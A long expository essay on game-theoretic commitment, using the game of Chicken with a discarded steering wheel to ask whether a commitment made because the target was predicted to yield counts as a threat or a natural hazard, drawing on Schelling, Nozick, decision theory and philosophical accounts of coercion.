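# Binding Oneself to a Harmful Course Because the Target Is Expected to Pay: Threat or Natural Hazard?

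## The puzzle of a binding move made because the target was expected to give way

In game theory, an agent makes a commitment when it gives up some of its later choices to influence what someone else will do. House buyers, trade unions, governments and blackmailers all make commitments, and economists and philosophers have long argued over how the people they target should respond. Much of the argument concerns the difference between threats and natural hazards. Everyone agrees that a driver should avoid a boulder rolling towards the road, since swerving doesn't make boulders roll more often. But a person who pays every blackmailer gives others a reason to blackmail them.

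One sort of commitment resembles both a threat and a natural hazard. An agent, the committer, binds itself to a harmful course and, like the boulder, cannot change it afterwards, whatever the other party, the target, does. But the committer bound itself only because it predicted that the target would give way, and like the blackmailer, it would have left the target alone if it had predicted refusal. Anyone who means to refuse threats and avoid hazards has to decide whether to treat such a commitment as a threat or a hazard.

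### A car without a steering wheel

The game of Chicken is the simplest example. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. Each cell of the table lists the committer's payoff first and the target's second.

| | Target swerves | Target drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Committer swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| Committer drives straight | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

The drivers can also agree to toss a coin over who swerves. Each then has an even chance of getting 5 or −1, an average of 2, which is better for both than swerving together. Assume they will settle on the coin toss if both cars keep their steering wheels.

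Before the race, the committer studies the target and concludes that it will swerve if it faces a car that cannot turn. So the committer removes its steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of the target. The target can now get −1 by swerving or −100 by driving straight. It swerves, and the committer gets 5. Compared with the coin toss, the committer gains 3 and the target loses 3. The total stays at 4, so removing the wheel only transferred value from the target to the committer.

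If the target swerves, the committer gets 3 more than the coin would have given it. If the target does not swerve, the committer gets −100 instead of the coin's 2, a loss of 102. Removing the wheel is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the target swerves is above 102/105, or about 97 percent. This makes it a responsive commitment, meaning one that the committer would not have made if it had predicted refusal.

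The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gave the classic account of such tactics in *The Strategy of Conflict*. In one example, a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would cost the buyer more than the house is worth, so the seller can take $16,000 or nothing. Schelling also considers a buyer who has made no bet but is resolved not to go higher because he is convinced the seller will capitulate. That buyer's firmness is responsive in the same way as the missing steering wheel.

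The textbook chapter *Strategic moves and commitment* says in its discussion of Chicken that a commitment works only if the other side can see it and the committer cannot undo it. Schelling treats the binding as a penalty that the committer attaches to every course but one, and a penalty can be too small. If the committer made a side bet that it would lose 50 by swerving, and the target drove on, it would still swerve, because −51 is better than −100. The penalty would have to be above 99 to hold it to its course. Throwing out the wheel avoids this problem by removing the option to swerve. This fits the formal definition that *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) takes from Renou, in which an unconditional commitment is a subset of one's available actions together with a promise to stay within it. Here the committer has reduced its set to "straight". *Open Problems in Cooperative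 AI* (2020) suggests that a hard-to-reverse action of this kind is perhaps the most common unilateral, unconditional commitment.

### Choosing an act and having a policy

Once the committer has thrown its steering wheel into the road, the target can ask both which act is best now and which policy is best to have. A policy assigns an action to every situation an agent might face, including situations that never arise. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes policies as mappings from observations to actions.

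In this game the target's policy must cover both a committer that still has its steering wheel and one that has thrown it away. Suppose two policies both accept the coin toss while the wheel is in place. If the wheel is gone, a target with the yielding policy swerves, and a target with the refusing policy drives straight. A committer that predicts well keeps its wheel when it faces the refusing target. That target averages 2 because of a response it never has to carry out. When the same committer faces the yielding target, it throws its wheel away, and the target ends with −1.

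The committer predicts what the target would do if the wheel were gone, a situation that may never exist. According to *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an online essay, decision theory starts to become game theory whenever predictors make counterfactual predictions of this kind. The order of moves also becomes hard to state. The committer acts before the target replies, but it acts on a forecast of that reply, so the target's policy has already shaped the move it is responding to. *The Commitment Races problem*, an essay about agents that hurry to bind themselves before others do, warns for this reason against reading "first" as clock time. The relevant order depends on how much each agent has learned about the other by the time it chooses.

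Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects from now on. A causal decision theorist compares acts by imagining each in turn, changing only what the act would cause. The target cannot restore the missing wheel by driving straight, so it treats the wheel as gone either way, compares −1 with −100, and swerves. It would do the same if the wheel had rusted through and dropped off. A causal decision theorist can still see the value of a reputation for refusing. The target would buy a binding promise to drive straight if one were for sale before the committer had decided, and Yudkowsky and Soares make the corresponding point about causal agents who face blackmail. But once the wheel is gone, such a target has no reason to drive straight. *The Commitment Races problem* calls agents who look only to future consequences both bullies and cowards: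 they commit against anyone likely to yield, and they yield to commitments already made, unless the effect on their reputation matters enough to stop them.

Logical decision theory is a family of views, including functional and updateless decision theory, on which an agent chooses as if settling the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe the agent as evaluating possible outputs of its decision function instead of possible physical acts. A good predictor has some model of the target's reasoning, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare the model and the target to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working out the same sum. Neither affects the other, but it would be odd to imagine one showing a different answer while the other stayed the same. They call this relation subjunctive dependence.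 So when the target imagines driving straight at a car without a wheel, it also imagines that the committer foresaw this and kept the wheel on. The target therefore associates swerving with a payoff of −1 and driving straight with a payoff of 2, so it drives straight.

This conclusion is hard to accept once the wheel is in the road, and if the committer has made a mistake, both lose 100. A logical decision theorist takes that risk into account when choosing a policy. Let *e* be the chance that the committer wrongly throws out its wheel against a target who will refuse. The refusing policy is then worth 2(1 − *e*) − 100*e*, or 2 − 102*e*. This is better than the −1 of a target who always yields and always faces a committer who has thrown out the wheel, as long as *e* is below 3/102, or about 2.9 percent. If the committer errs more often than that, yielding is the better policy and the theorist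 swerves.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the advantage as "costless commitment". An agent facing an accurate predictor treats its own decision process as if it were as transparent as a public commitment, so it gets the benefits of a binding promise without needing anything to enforce it. This works better when the predictor is more accurate.

Not everyone accepts that functional decision theory is a theory of rational choice. In a critical review, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz traces the proposal to how Yudkowsky and Soares judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational, which is by how good it is for the agent. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (LessWrong is an internet forum where people discuss these theories) suggests that functional and causal decision theorists are not rivals, since the former are working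 out what to commit to. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that nobody has a general method for working out which things depend on an agent's decision procedure, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The problem matters here because the boulder and the missing wheel differ in whether they depend on an agent's decision procedure.

### What "a harm regardless of the response" can mean

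The phrase "a harm that comes regardless of the response" fits three quite different arrangements. It is a natural description of a binding move's result because the committer will not change course whatever the target does.

The harm may happen even if the target pays. In Chicken, for example, the committer might rig its car to ram the target whichever way the target turns. The target then gets −100 whether it drives straight or swerves, so it gains nothing by giving way. Schelling explains why an extortionist would not want this. A threat needs a matching promise to spare those who comply. In one of his games, the second player defies the threat because defying it yields 1 and complying yields 0. Once the threatener adds a promise of leniency, complying yields 4 and the threat succeeds. Likewise, a government cannot get spies to reveal themselves by vowing to hunt them down no matter what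 it takes, unless it also promises immunity to those who come forward. A committer that binds itself in the hope of payment therefore has no reason to set up a harm that payment does not prevent, unless the target misunderstands the arrangement.

A different committer makes a fixed move and leaves the target to choose between a bad outcome and a worse one. The driver without a steering wheel is an example. He does the same thing whatever the target does, but the crash happens only if the target drives on. Schelling discusses a group of such tactics under the heading of relinquishing the initiative. Striking railway workers in Japan sat down on the tracks, leaving the train crews to determine whether anybody got hurt. In a comic strip, an American pilot who isn't authorized to start fighting drops petrol in a burning ring around enemy ships and leaves it to their crews to reverse engines in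 time.

In the remaining arrangement, the committer sets up a rule of the form "pay or be harmed" and makes itself unable to withdraw it after a refusal. Yudkowsky and Soares call one such case Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer holds information that incriminates both her and the target. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts the target's response perfectly and starts the program only if she predicts payment. Here the target's reply decides whether the harm comes, although it cannot change the rule.

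The fixed move is the central case of the puzzle, and the rule that nobody can withdraw is a close variant. The target's position is nearly the same in both. It can lose a little or lose a lot, and pleading is useless because the committer no longer has a decision to make. In both cases a refusal would also hurt the committer as badly as the target, which is why the committer acts only on a confident prediction. (A common intuition has it that a threat is plausible only when it would hurt the threatened party more. Schelling rejects this: if the target believes in the commitment, only the target's own preferences decide what it does next.)

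The steering wheel is the harder case because, unlike the blackmailer's program, a car without a steering wheel contains no demand. The program specifies a sum and a deadline, so anyone who read the code would see that it was there to extract money. Someone who inspected the car without knowing its history would find a heavy object moving in a straight line, just as they would if they inspected a boulder.

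### Form and origin

The resemblance to the boulder lies in the form of the commitment, and the resemblance to the blackmailer lies in its origin.

Schelling distinguishes an ordinary commitment from a threat by its form, namely whether the committer's course of action depends on the target's reply. An ordinary commitment fixes a course of action and gives the committer the advantage of moving first, while a threat fixes a course of reaction and ties the committer to a strategy for moving second. Conditional commitments can achieve things that unconditional ones cannot. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation. A player who commits to cooperating unconditionally only invites the other to defect, but a player who commits to cooperating if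 the other does gives the other a reason to cooperate. In Chicken, however, a fixed move is enough, because the best reply to a car that is certain to go straight is to swerve. A committer can therefore extract a concession without making a conditional threat.

The question about origin is whether the committer made the commitment because of the policy it predicted the target would have. We can test this by imagining that the target had a different policy, with everything else the same, and asking whether the committer would still have made the commitment. Correlation alone does not pass the test. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast a predictor with an imaginary lesion that causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking. Smokers get cancer more often, but the lesion does not depend on what the smoker will decide, so abstaining would not protect anyone. Rockfalls are like the lesion. If timid drivers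 happened to prefer mountain roads, they would meet more falling rocks than bold drivers do, but a timid driver who resolved never to swerve again would meet just as many as before.

Crossing the two questions gives four cases.

| | Made because of the target's predicted policy | Present whatever the target's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Course of action depends on the reply | A plain blackmailer, who demands money after predicting payment | A householder who will call the police on any trespasser who stays |
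| Course of action does not depend on the reply | The driver who removes the steering wheel after predicting that the target swerves | A rockfall |

An example of the plain blackmailer comes from *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, which describes a near-perfect predictor who knows something embarrassing and will publish it unless the target pays $100. Making the threat has a small downside for the blackmailer, who would not have made it without predicting payment. Mechanical Blackmail belongs in the same cell, since the program's behaviour depends on whether the money arrives. The householder comes from Schelling, who prefers the word "warning" where the speaker would have reason to carry out the declared response anyway. Calling the police on a trespasser would be in the householder's interest even if trespassers were known never to leave when asked.

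Three of these cells are fairly easy for a target who wants to refuse threats and avoid hazards. The target refuses the blackmailer, leaves when the householder asks, and steers round the rocks. The driver without a steering wheel is harder to classify, because this case has the form of the rockfall and the origin of the blackmail. A causal decision theorist swerves however the case is classified, because only the payoffs from now on matter and they favour swerving. For a target with a policy of refusing threats, the choice depends on whether form or origin makes something a threat. If form does, the oncoming car counts as a hazard and the target swerves, which gives every committer who can predict this a reason to throw out its wheel. If origin does, the car counts as a threat and the target drives straight at it, even though it can no longer turn.

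## What counts as a threat

In everyday speech, a threat can be something a person says or something dangerous about a situation. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, separate these two senses. "Pay or I'll hurt you" is a threat in the sense of a message, while a loose boulder above a road is a threat only in the sense of a danger. A car without a steering wheel is a danger, but the committer may have said nothing. A target that intends to refuse threats still wants to avoid dangers like the boulder, so it needs a stricter definition than the everyday one. Some definitions depend on the form of the committer's move. Others depend on why the committer made it, or on how the target's position compares with a baseline, the situation used to judge whether the move leaves the target worse off.

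### An act the committer would rather not perform

In Schelling's definition, a person makes a threat when he declares that in some contingency he will do "what he would manifestly prefer not to do", and the other party's behaviour decides whether the contingency arises. In one of Schelling's examples, a man threatens to blow up both himself and his companion unless the companion closes the window. The companion can ignore the threat unless the man has left himself no choice but to carry it out.

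The driver without a steering wheel meets only half of the definition. If the target drives straight, the driver will too, which it would rather not do because it will lose 100 instead of the 1 it would have lost by swerving. But it will drive straight whatever the target does, so by Schelling's definition the missing wheel is an ordinary commitment, while the program in Mechanical Blackmail is a threat.

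In Chicken, a threat and an unconditional commitment differ very little. Suppose the committer keeps its steering wheel and binds itself to the rule "if you drive straight, so will I", which is a threat by Schelling's definition. If the target swerves, the committer is free to choose, and it drives straight because 5 is better than 0. It therefore drives straight in both cases, just as it would if it had thrown away the wheel. Schelling argues that in games where two players have two options each, a threat is worth making only if it gets more than moving first would; otherwise, an unconditional commitment is enough. In Chicken, moving first gets the committer 5, the highest payoff in the table. Schelling's list of ways to bind oneself to a threat also includes driving too fast to stop in time, which has the same effect as throwing away the wheel.

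Game theory textbooks often define a threat as a declared response that would harm both the target and the person who carries it out. Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), explains why the harm to the threatener matters. A country that says it will fight if attacked is only describing its own incentives, as is a householder who says he will call the police on a trespasser. Someone who threatens to bump a car that doesn't give way has no incentive to carry out the threat, before the event or after. His only incentive is to bind himself to it, in the hope that he will never have to act.

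In Chicken, suppose the target drives straight. If the committer also drives straight instead of swerving, the target's payoff falls from 5 to −100 and the committer's falls from −1 to −100. Because both are worse off, driving straight is a threat under the textbook definition. But the definition requires comparing two available responses, and the committer can no longer swerve once it has discarded the wheel. Throwing out the wheel therefore counts as a threat, but the definition can't be applied to the car that results.

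### Changing the game and describing it

Spoken threats often lack an "if". In *Is that a threat?*, Schiller calls a threat conditional when the speaker states both the harm and the conduct that will bring it on. In a categorical threat the speaker states only the harm, as when a man on a train tells noisy teenagers that he is going to fill them with bullets. In a covert threat the speaker only hints at the harm. Schiller imagines two opponents in a lawsuit having lunch. One says he must leave to see his lawyer, and the other, toying with a bottle of malt vinegar, tells him to be careful getting up in case some splashes in his eye.

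Categorical threats are easy to confuse with announcements. Under Schiller's test, a statement is a threat if the hearer can work out from the context how to prevent the harm. Suppose three friends want to see one film, and a fourth, who wants to see another, says, "I'm going home." She has made a threat if she would stay for the film she prefers, but an announcement if she has just remembered that she left the oven on, since the others can then do nothing to keep her. A medieval torturer who tells a prisoner that he is taking him to the iron maiden is also making an announcement, because nothing the prisoner does will change the plan.

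Suppose the committer shouts "I'm going straight!" while throwing the steering wheel out of the window. If the harm in question is the crash, Schiller's test makes the shout a categorical threat, because the target can easily prevent the crash. The crash is also the only part of the plan that would make anybody swerve. The shout looks like the torturer's announcement if we consider only the car's direction, which the target can't change.

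Schiller's account of what threats do supports the same conclusion. He treats a threat as an attempt to convince another player that the game has changed and that their preferred option will now probably bring retaliation. In an example he takes from a textbook, Big Monkey decides whether to climb a tree for food or wait, and then Little Monkey makes the same choice. If Big Monkey waits and Little Monkey climbs, they get 9 and 1. If Big Monkey climbs and Little Monkey waits, they get 4 each, and if both wait they get nothing. Without a threat, Big Monkey waits and Little Monkey climbs. But if Little Monkey says beforehand that it will wait no matter what, and Big Monkey believes it, Big Monkey climbs, because climbing gets it 4 and waiting gets it 0. Schiller counts this declaration as a threat even though it contains no condition. It has the same effect as the committer throwing away its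 wheel, except that Little Monkey could still change its mind.

For Schiller, a warning gives someone information about the game they are already in. If I see you step onto a weak rope bridge and shout that it will break, I am warning you. He finds it harder to classify a speaker who intends to push the other person off the bridge and says so, since this is also true information. One relevant difference is that the speaker must still decide whether to push after the other person steps forward, whereas nobody decides whether a rope snaps.

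By that standard the car without a wheel resembles the weak bridge, because the committer has no decision left, although somebody made the car that way. Schelling deals with this in a footnote about people who commit themselves first and tell the other party afterwards. If the committer discards its wheel on an empty stretch of road and then telephones the target, discarding the wheel changes the committer's real incentives, and the call is in effect a warning. So a committer who says it is only warning the target is right about the call. A bystander who shouted the same news would also be giving a warning, but would not have discarded the wheel.

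### Why the target must be able to escape the harm

The committer's act is unconditional, but the harm to the target still depends on whether the target pays. Research on coercion between states suggests that the second fact matters more. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro build on Schelling's point that a threat needs a matching promise. They argue that a target gives in only if it believes that it will be punished for refusing and spared if it complies.

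Let *q* be the chance of harm if the target refuses, *r* the chance of harm if it pays, and *H* the size of the harm. Paying reduces the expected harm by (*q* − *r*)*H*, so a target concerned only with this encounter should pay if that reduction is greater than the price. If *q* and *r* are equal, paying does not reduce the expected harm, however large *H* is.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 came close to being a threat without a credible assurance. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, describes how hackers locked the files on 230,000 computers in 150 countries and demanded between $300 and $600 for each. Victims had no reason to think they would get their files back, and the hackers made little effort to restore them. A week later only about three hundred victims had paid, just over 0.1 percent. Payment also depends on many other things, such as whether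 victims have backups, so the low figure isn't a clean measure of how much the missing assurance mattered. Cebul and colleagues tested the role of assurances more directly by asking a sample of Americans about an imaginary confrontation with China. People were more willing to accept China's demands when its threats and its assurances were both credible. When the scenario made China more powerful, people believed its threats more and its assurances less.

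The committer in Chicken doesn't have this problem. A car that cannot turn will certainly hit a target that drives straight and cannot chase one that swerves, so *q* is 1 and *r* is 0. The committer leaves the target as the only one who can prevent the crash. Schelling compares such tactics to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who could still have prevented an accident after the other party no longer could.

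The missing wheel therefore puts as much pressure on the target as the most credible conditional threat could. This counts against any definition of a threat that requires the committer's own act to be conditional. The committer has leverage because the target's fate depends on the target's choice, whether the committer has promised to react or has fixed its course.

### Worse off than what?

But in trade, too, what happens to a customer depends on whether the customer pays. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to prevent threats, gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. If Bob pays, Alice ends up with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. Compared with that outcome,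 paying makes both of them better off, just as a sale benefits both buyer and seller. Alice's demand looks like extortion only when we compare Bob's $9,000 with the $10,000 he would have had if she had left him alone.

The simplest baseline is that the committer does nothing. Before the race, a committer that does nothing keeps its wheel and goes on to the coin toss, which is worth 2 to the target. Against a car without a wheel, the target can get −1 at best, so discarding the wheel counts as a threat. But in a moving car, doing nothing could also mean taking one's hands off the wheel, and then the car goes straight on. Compared with that baseline, discarding the wheel leaves the target no worse off. Whether it counts as a threat therefore depends on what we call inaction and on the moment from which we measure it.

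Inaction is also a poor baseline when someone ought to act. The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed a rescuer who demands something from a drowning man before pulling him out. If the baseline is inaction, the rescuer counts as making an offer, not a threat, even if rescuing people is his job.

Nozick proposed a different baseline in his 1969 essay "Coercion", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the starting point for most later work. On his account, a threat makes someone worse off than they would be in the "normal or natural or expected course of events". To apply this, we compare the consequence the target likes less with what would normally happen. A passer-by who keeps her money normally comes to no harm, so a robber who will hurt her for keeping it is making a threat. A travel agent who won't hand over a free holiday is not making a threat, because people don't normally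 get free holidays. In our version of Chicken, the target normally gets a coin toss worth 2 but will now get −100 if it drives straight, so the missing wheel is again a threat.

"Expected" can mean either what we predict or what we are entitled to. In an example from Nozick, a slave owner beats his slave every day and one day offers to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. Compared with the beating the slave predicted, this is an offer. But nobody should be beaten or enslaved, and by that moral baseline the owner has made a threat. The two meanings can also give different answers in a game of Chicken. If drivers in some town always threw out their steering wheels, a target there would predict an opponent without one, and so would face no threat by the predictive baseline. By the moral baseline, the answer depends on what drivers in Chicken owe each other, which isn't obvious.

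Philosophers have proposed several ways to settle such conflicts. Nozick would use whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the one with no beatings, and the target presumably prefers the one in which its opponent can steer, so both face threats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide every case, not only those where the baselines disagree. But most people would prefer free electricity, and a company that cuts off customers who don't pay is hardly threatening them in the relevant sense. Alan Wertheimer always uses a moral baseline. On his account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it will leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, and it coerces them only if they also have no reasonable alternative to giving in. A target facing −100 has no reasonable alternative, at least within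 this one race, but whether it faces a threat still depends on what it was entitled to.

One way to try to avoid these questions is to compare the target's situation with what it would be if the committer had never existed. This test correctly classes the slave owner's proposal as a threat, because the slave would not be beaten if there were no owner. In Chicken, however, it classes every competitor as a threat. Without the committer the target would have an empty road, so even an opponent who kept the wheel and offered a fair coin toss would leave it worse off. A lifeguard who demands payment from a drowning man would still be making an offer, because the man would drown if there were no rescuer.

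David Zimmerman proposes a narrower comparison, which removes the interference but not the person who interferes. He imagines someone destitute on an island whose only employer pays a pittance and prevents anyone from building boats. A job on those terms is better than starving, but the right comparison is with an island where people can build boats and leave. In Chicken, the corresponding comparison is with a race in which the committer is present and keeps its wheel. On this test, discarding the wheel is coercive, but entering the race does not by itself make someone a threat. To apply the test, however, we have to say which of the committer's acts are interference.

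### The committer's reason

Nozick also distinguished threats from warnings without relying on a view about what is normal. The two may use the same words and describe the same harm, so he separated them by asking why the harm would occur. *Coercion (2026)*, a course handout on Nozick's essay, states the condition for a threat: part of the speaker's reason for bringing about the harm is that it makes the target's other option worse. Nozick's cases, each of which has a counterpart on the road, concern an employer whose workers are about to vote on joining a union.

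| Employer | Matching driver | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Would rather stay open, but commits to closing to deter a vote for the union | Would rather swerve than crash, but discards the wheel to make the target give way | Threat |
| Doesn't mind closing, and says it will close to deter the vote | Doesn't mind crashing, and says it will drive straight to make the target give way | Threat |
| Would close anyway if the union won, and says so to deter the vote | Lost the wheel in an accident, and holds it up to make the target give way | Warning, though disputed |
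| Would close anyway if the union won, and says so only to inform the workers | Lost the wheel in an accident, and holds it up only to inform the target | Warning |

Our committer belongs in the top row. It has set itself on a collision course because that makes driving straight worse for the target. The disputed row best shows what the condition does. The driver whose wheel fell off wants the target to swerve just as much as our committer does, and shows the wheel for that reason, but didn't lose it for that reason. Nozick's intuition is that this driver only warns, because the wish to influence the target explains the message and not the danger. The handout compares this to a teacher who warns a lazy student that he will fail. The teacher hopes the student will work harder, but would fail him for bad work in any case.

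Nozick's condition differs slightly from responsiveness. A commitment is responsive if the committer would not have made it had they predicted refusal. The handout's example is a robber who bets that his victim will refuse, then demands money at gunpoint. He means to shoot if the victim refuses, so he is making a real threat. But he hopes for a refusal, and predicting one would encourage him, so his commitment is not responsive.

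Nozick's conditions for coercion require the coercer to communicate something to the target. He considers separately people who say nothing but arrange matters so that bad consequences will obviously follow, which the handout calls deterrence without a threat. A committer who silently discards its steering wheel might be doing this. The handout suggests that the target could still fairly complain of being forced if the other party made the arrangement to stop the target from acting. If so, the target has the same grounds for objecting to this tactic as to a threat, even though the tactic has a different name.

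### A committer that ignores incentives

*Factors of extortion scenarios* calls the idea of a default vague, and suggests that it might be what an agent would do if it were just maximising its own utility. Taken literally, this definition gives the wrong answer for the missing wheel. The committer was maximising its own utility when it threw the wheel out, because it predicted that the target would swerve.

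A more careful version, from online discussion of blackmail, defines the baseline as what the committer would do if it did not model the target as responding to incentives. Alice would then never spend $500 to destroy Bob's money, since she would not expect this to influence him. A committer who thought the other driver would behave the same whatever they saw would have no reason to discard the wheel visibly. Discarding it therefore departs from the baseline, and the target faces a threat.

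One objection is that "someone who doesn't respond to incentives" doesn't specify how the driver behaves. Such a driver might always swerve, never swerve or decide at random, and the committer's best course depends on which. Suppose the driver swerves with probability *p* and, being unresponsive, cannot agree to a coin toss. Driving straight is worth 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) to the committer and swerving is worth −(1 − *p*), so driving straight is better if *p* is above 99/104, or about 95 percent. If the committer imagines a driver who nearly always swerves, its default is therefore to drive straight with its wheel still attached. This means the default sometimes includes the harm that the target suffers when the committer discards the wheel, even though it never includes discarding the wheel.

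A more serious objection is that a committer could change its own preferences. If it came to enjoy collisions, it would drive at the target even if it thought the target was a statue. Harming the target would then be its default, and an offer to turn aside for payment would look like trade.

Such commitments can arise in ordinary situations. Schelling suggests that when two cars dispute the right of way, the driver who first becomes fully and visibly insured wins, because he no longer has an incentive to avoid an accident. He also mentions people who give the power to punish to sadists. In another example, a house's owner will accept anything above 10, one buyer would pay up to 15, and another would pay up to 25. The keener buyer might pay his rival to stay out of the bidding. The rival can ask for at most 5, since that is all he could have gained by competing. But if he first binds himself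 to buy the house for 20 and keep it or destroy it unless he gets his share, he can ask for more, because he has in effect changed what the house is worth to him.

Ordinary anger may also bind someone to a harmful course. In a game that Dufwenberg and colleagues study, the first player can share, leaving 7 for herself and 13 for the second player, or she can grab. If she grabs, the second player can accept 3 and leave her with 17, or punish her so that both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept. In their model, a player's frustration is the gap between the payoff he expected and the best he can still get, and frustration makes the other player's gains painful to him. If he expected 13, his frustration after a grab is 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − 170θ to him, where θ measures how readily he turns frustration into aggression, so he prefers to punish if θ is above 3/170,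 or about 0.018. If he had expected her to grab, he would feel no frustration and would accept the 3. When both players believe his threat to punish, he expects the 13, and that expectation gives him a real wish to carry out the threat if she grabs. In their experiment, communicated threats led to more costly punishment.

We can answer the objection by applying the same test one step earlier and asking whether the committer would have taken up a love of collisions if it had not expected people to respond to it. If not, the prediction explains the new preference just as it explains the missing wheel, and the target still faces a threat. By the same test, an insured driver has made a threat if they bought the insurance to win disputes at junctions, but not if they bought it to cover repair bills.

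The reply works only where a preference has a history of this kind. A driver who was born liking collisions would pass the test, and the target would have to treat him as a hazard. People who became dangerous because others generally give way, without considering this particular target, fall in between. It is open to dispute how much the danger must depend on the target's own policy to count as a threat.

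### Is "threat" only a name for what one refuses?

A sceptic may suspect that people call a proposal "blackmail" only after they have decided not to cooperate with it, so these definitions can't help them decide. If so, the advice "never give in to blackmail" means only "never give in when you shouldn't", and doesn't tell the target which cases those are. The sceptic's best argument is about the baseline, the situation with which the target compares its options. Once the target faces a car without a steering wheel, a race between two steerable cars can no longer happen, and is as unreal as a race in which a stranger hands the target $1,000. The sceptic asks why the target should use the first race as its baseline and not the second.

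Definitions based on form are not circular, because anyone can check from the payoffs whether a response would hurt both sides without first deciding what to do about it. But such definitions don't help someone decide what to refuse. Schelling counts most of society's threats to prosecute crimes as threats in his sense, and refusing to give in to those would mean committing crimes.

Moral baselines are more exposed to the sceptic's objection. To use Wertheimer's, the target must already know what it is entitled to, which is much of what it wanted to find out. Nozick's rule for conflicting baselines comes closest to what the sceptic describes. Under that rule, the recipient's preferred baseline applies, and a recipient who would like to refuse will naturally prefer the one that makes the proposal a threat.

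Definitions that refer to the committer's prediction do better. They also explain why the steerable car is a more relevant comparison than the generous stranger. The committer would have kept its wheel if it had predicted refusal, whereas no policy of the target's would have produced the $1,000. The test is whether the committer would still have removed the wheel if it had predicted that the target would drive straight at a car without one. It would not have, however the target in fact classifies the case. The test is therefore not circular even when the target's policy is "refuse whatever counts as a threat", although the committer's actual prediction then depends on how the target classifies the missing wheel.

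This test is not enough to define a threat, because it also counts trade as one. The travel agent would not have made his sales pitch if he had predicted refusal. The obvious fix is to ask whether the target is worse off than if the other party had predicted refusal. The customer is not, because he would otherwise have had no holiday to consider. The driver facing a car without a wheel is worse off, because he would otherwise have had the coin toss. A driver facing a rockfall is no worse off by this measure, because the rocks would have fallen anyway.

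Under the repaired definition, the owner's proposal to the slave is not a threat, because an owner who predicted refusal would have beaten him that day as on any other, so the proposal has not made him worse off. This is hard to accept as an account of coercion, since we would not hold the slave responsible for what he did to escape a beating. But the definition is correct about what refusing could achieve. A reputation for refusal would not have spared the slave any beatings, whereas it would have stopped the committer from removing the steering wheel. Whether someone acted under coercion and whether a policy of refusal would have protected them are different questions, and the word "threat" is commonly used for both.

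## Threat or natural hazard: the argument on each side

A driver known for refusing to give way would never have met the car without a steering wheel, but would have met just as many falling rocks as anyone else. We can therefore define a natural hazard for a target as a danger that would have been just as likely to arise whatever the target's policy was.

Everyday definitions go by physical origin instead. The *Natural Hazard* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, repeats the US Department of Homeland Security's definition of a natural hazard as a source of harm created by "a meteorological, environmental, or geological phenomenon". By that standard, an earthquake is a natural hazard and a car never is. If the test is whether the harm is independent of the target's policy, a car that lost its wheel to rust is a natural hazard, because the rust would have spread whether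 the target was timid or bold. A rockslide is not a natural hazard if somebody loosened the rocks because drivers on that road usually pay him to clear them.

Governments face the same distinction when they divide money between defences against terrorists and defences against storms. In Zhuang and Bier's (2007) model of this choice, *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, the chance that a disaster destroys a building depends only on how much the defender has spent on protecting it. The chance that an attack destroys it also depends on the attacker's effort, which the attacker adjusts to the defences. Stronger defences can make an attacker give up because attacking is less profitable, or put in more effort to compensate. A sea wall reduces the damage from a storm but doesn't change how often storms occur. Similarly, a boulder is a natural hazard even though a driver can prevent the crash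 by swerving.

### Measuring dependence on a policy

Let *y* be the chance that the committer makes its commitment if the target's policy is to yield, and *n* the chance if the target's policy is to refuse. Then *y* − *n* measures how much the commitment depends on that policy.

| | Chance if the policy is to yield (*y*) | Chance if the policy is to refuse (*n*) | Dependence (*y* − *n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
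| A rockfall on a bad road | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A committer that predicts perfectly and acts only against those who will yield | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A committer that misjudges one target in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A robber who has bet that his victim will refuse, and who predicts perfectly | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The score is zero for a rockfall and one for someone whose commitment depends entirely on whether the target is expected to pay. It can be negative when a policy of refusing attracts the harm, as with a robber who has bet that the target will refuse.

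The two chances have to describe the same target with different policies, since timid and bold drivers may also take different roads. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) defines such a measure for Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take only a closed box or also take a second box that holds a small sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the second box. Sjölander imagines an outside intervention that changes how the agent makes decisions, and asks how much this changes the chance that the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes.

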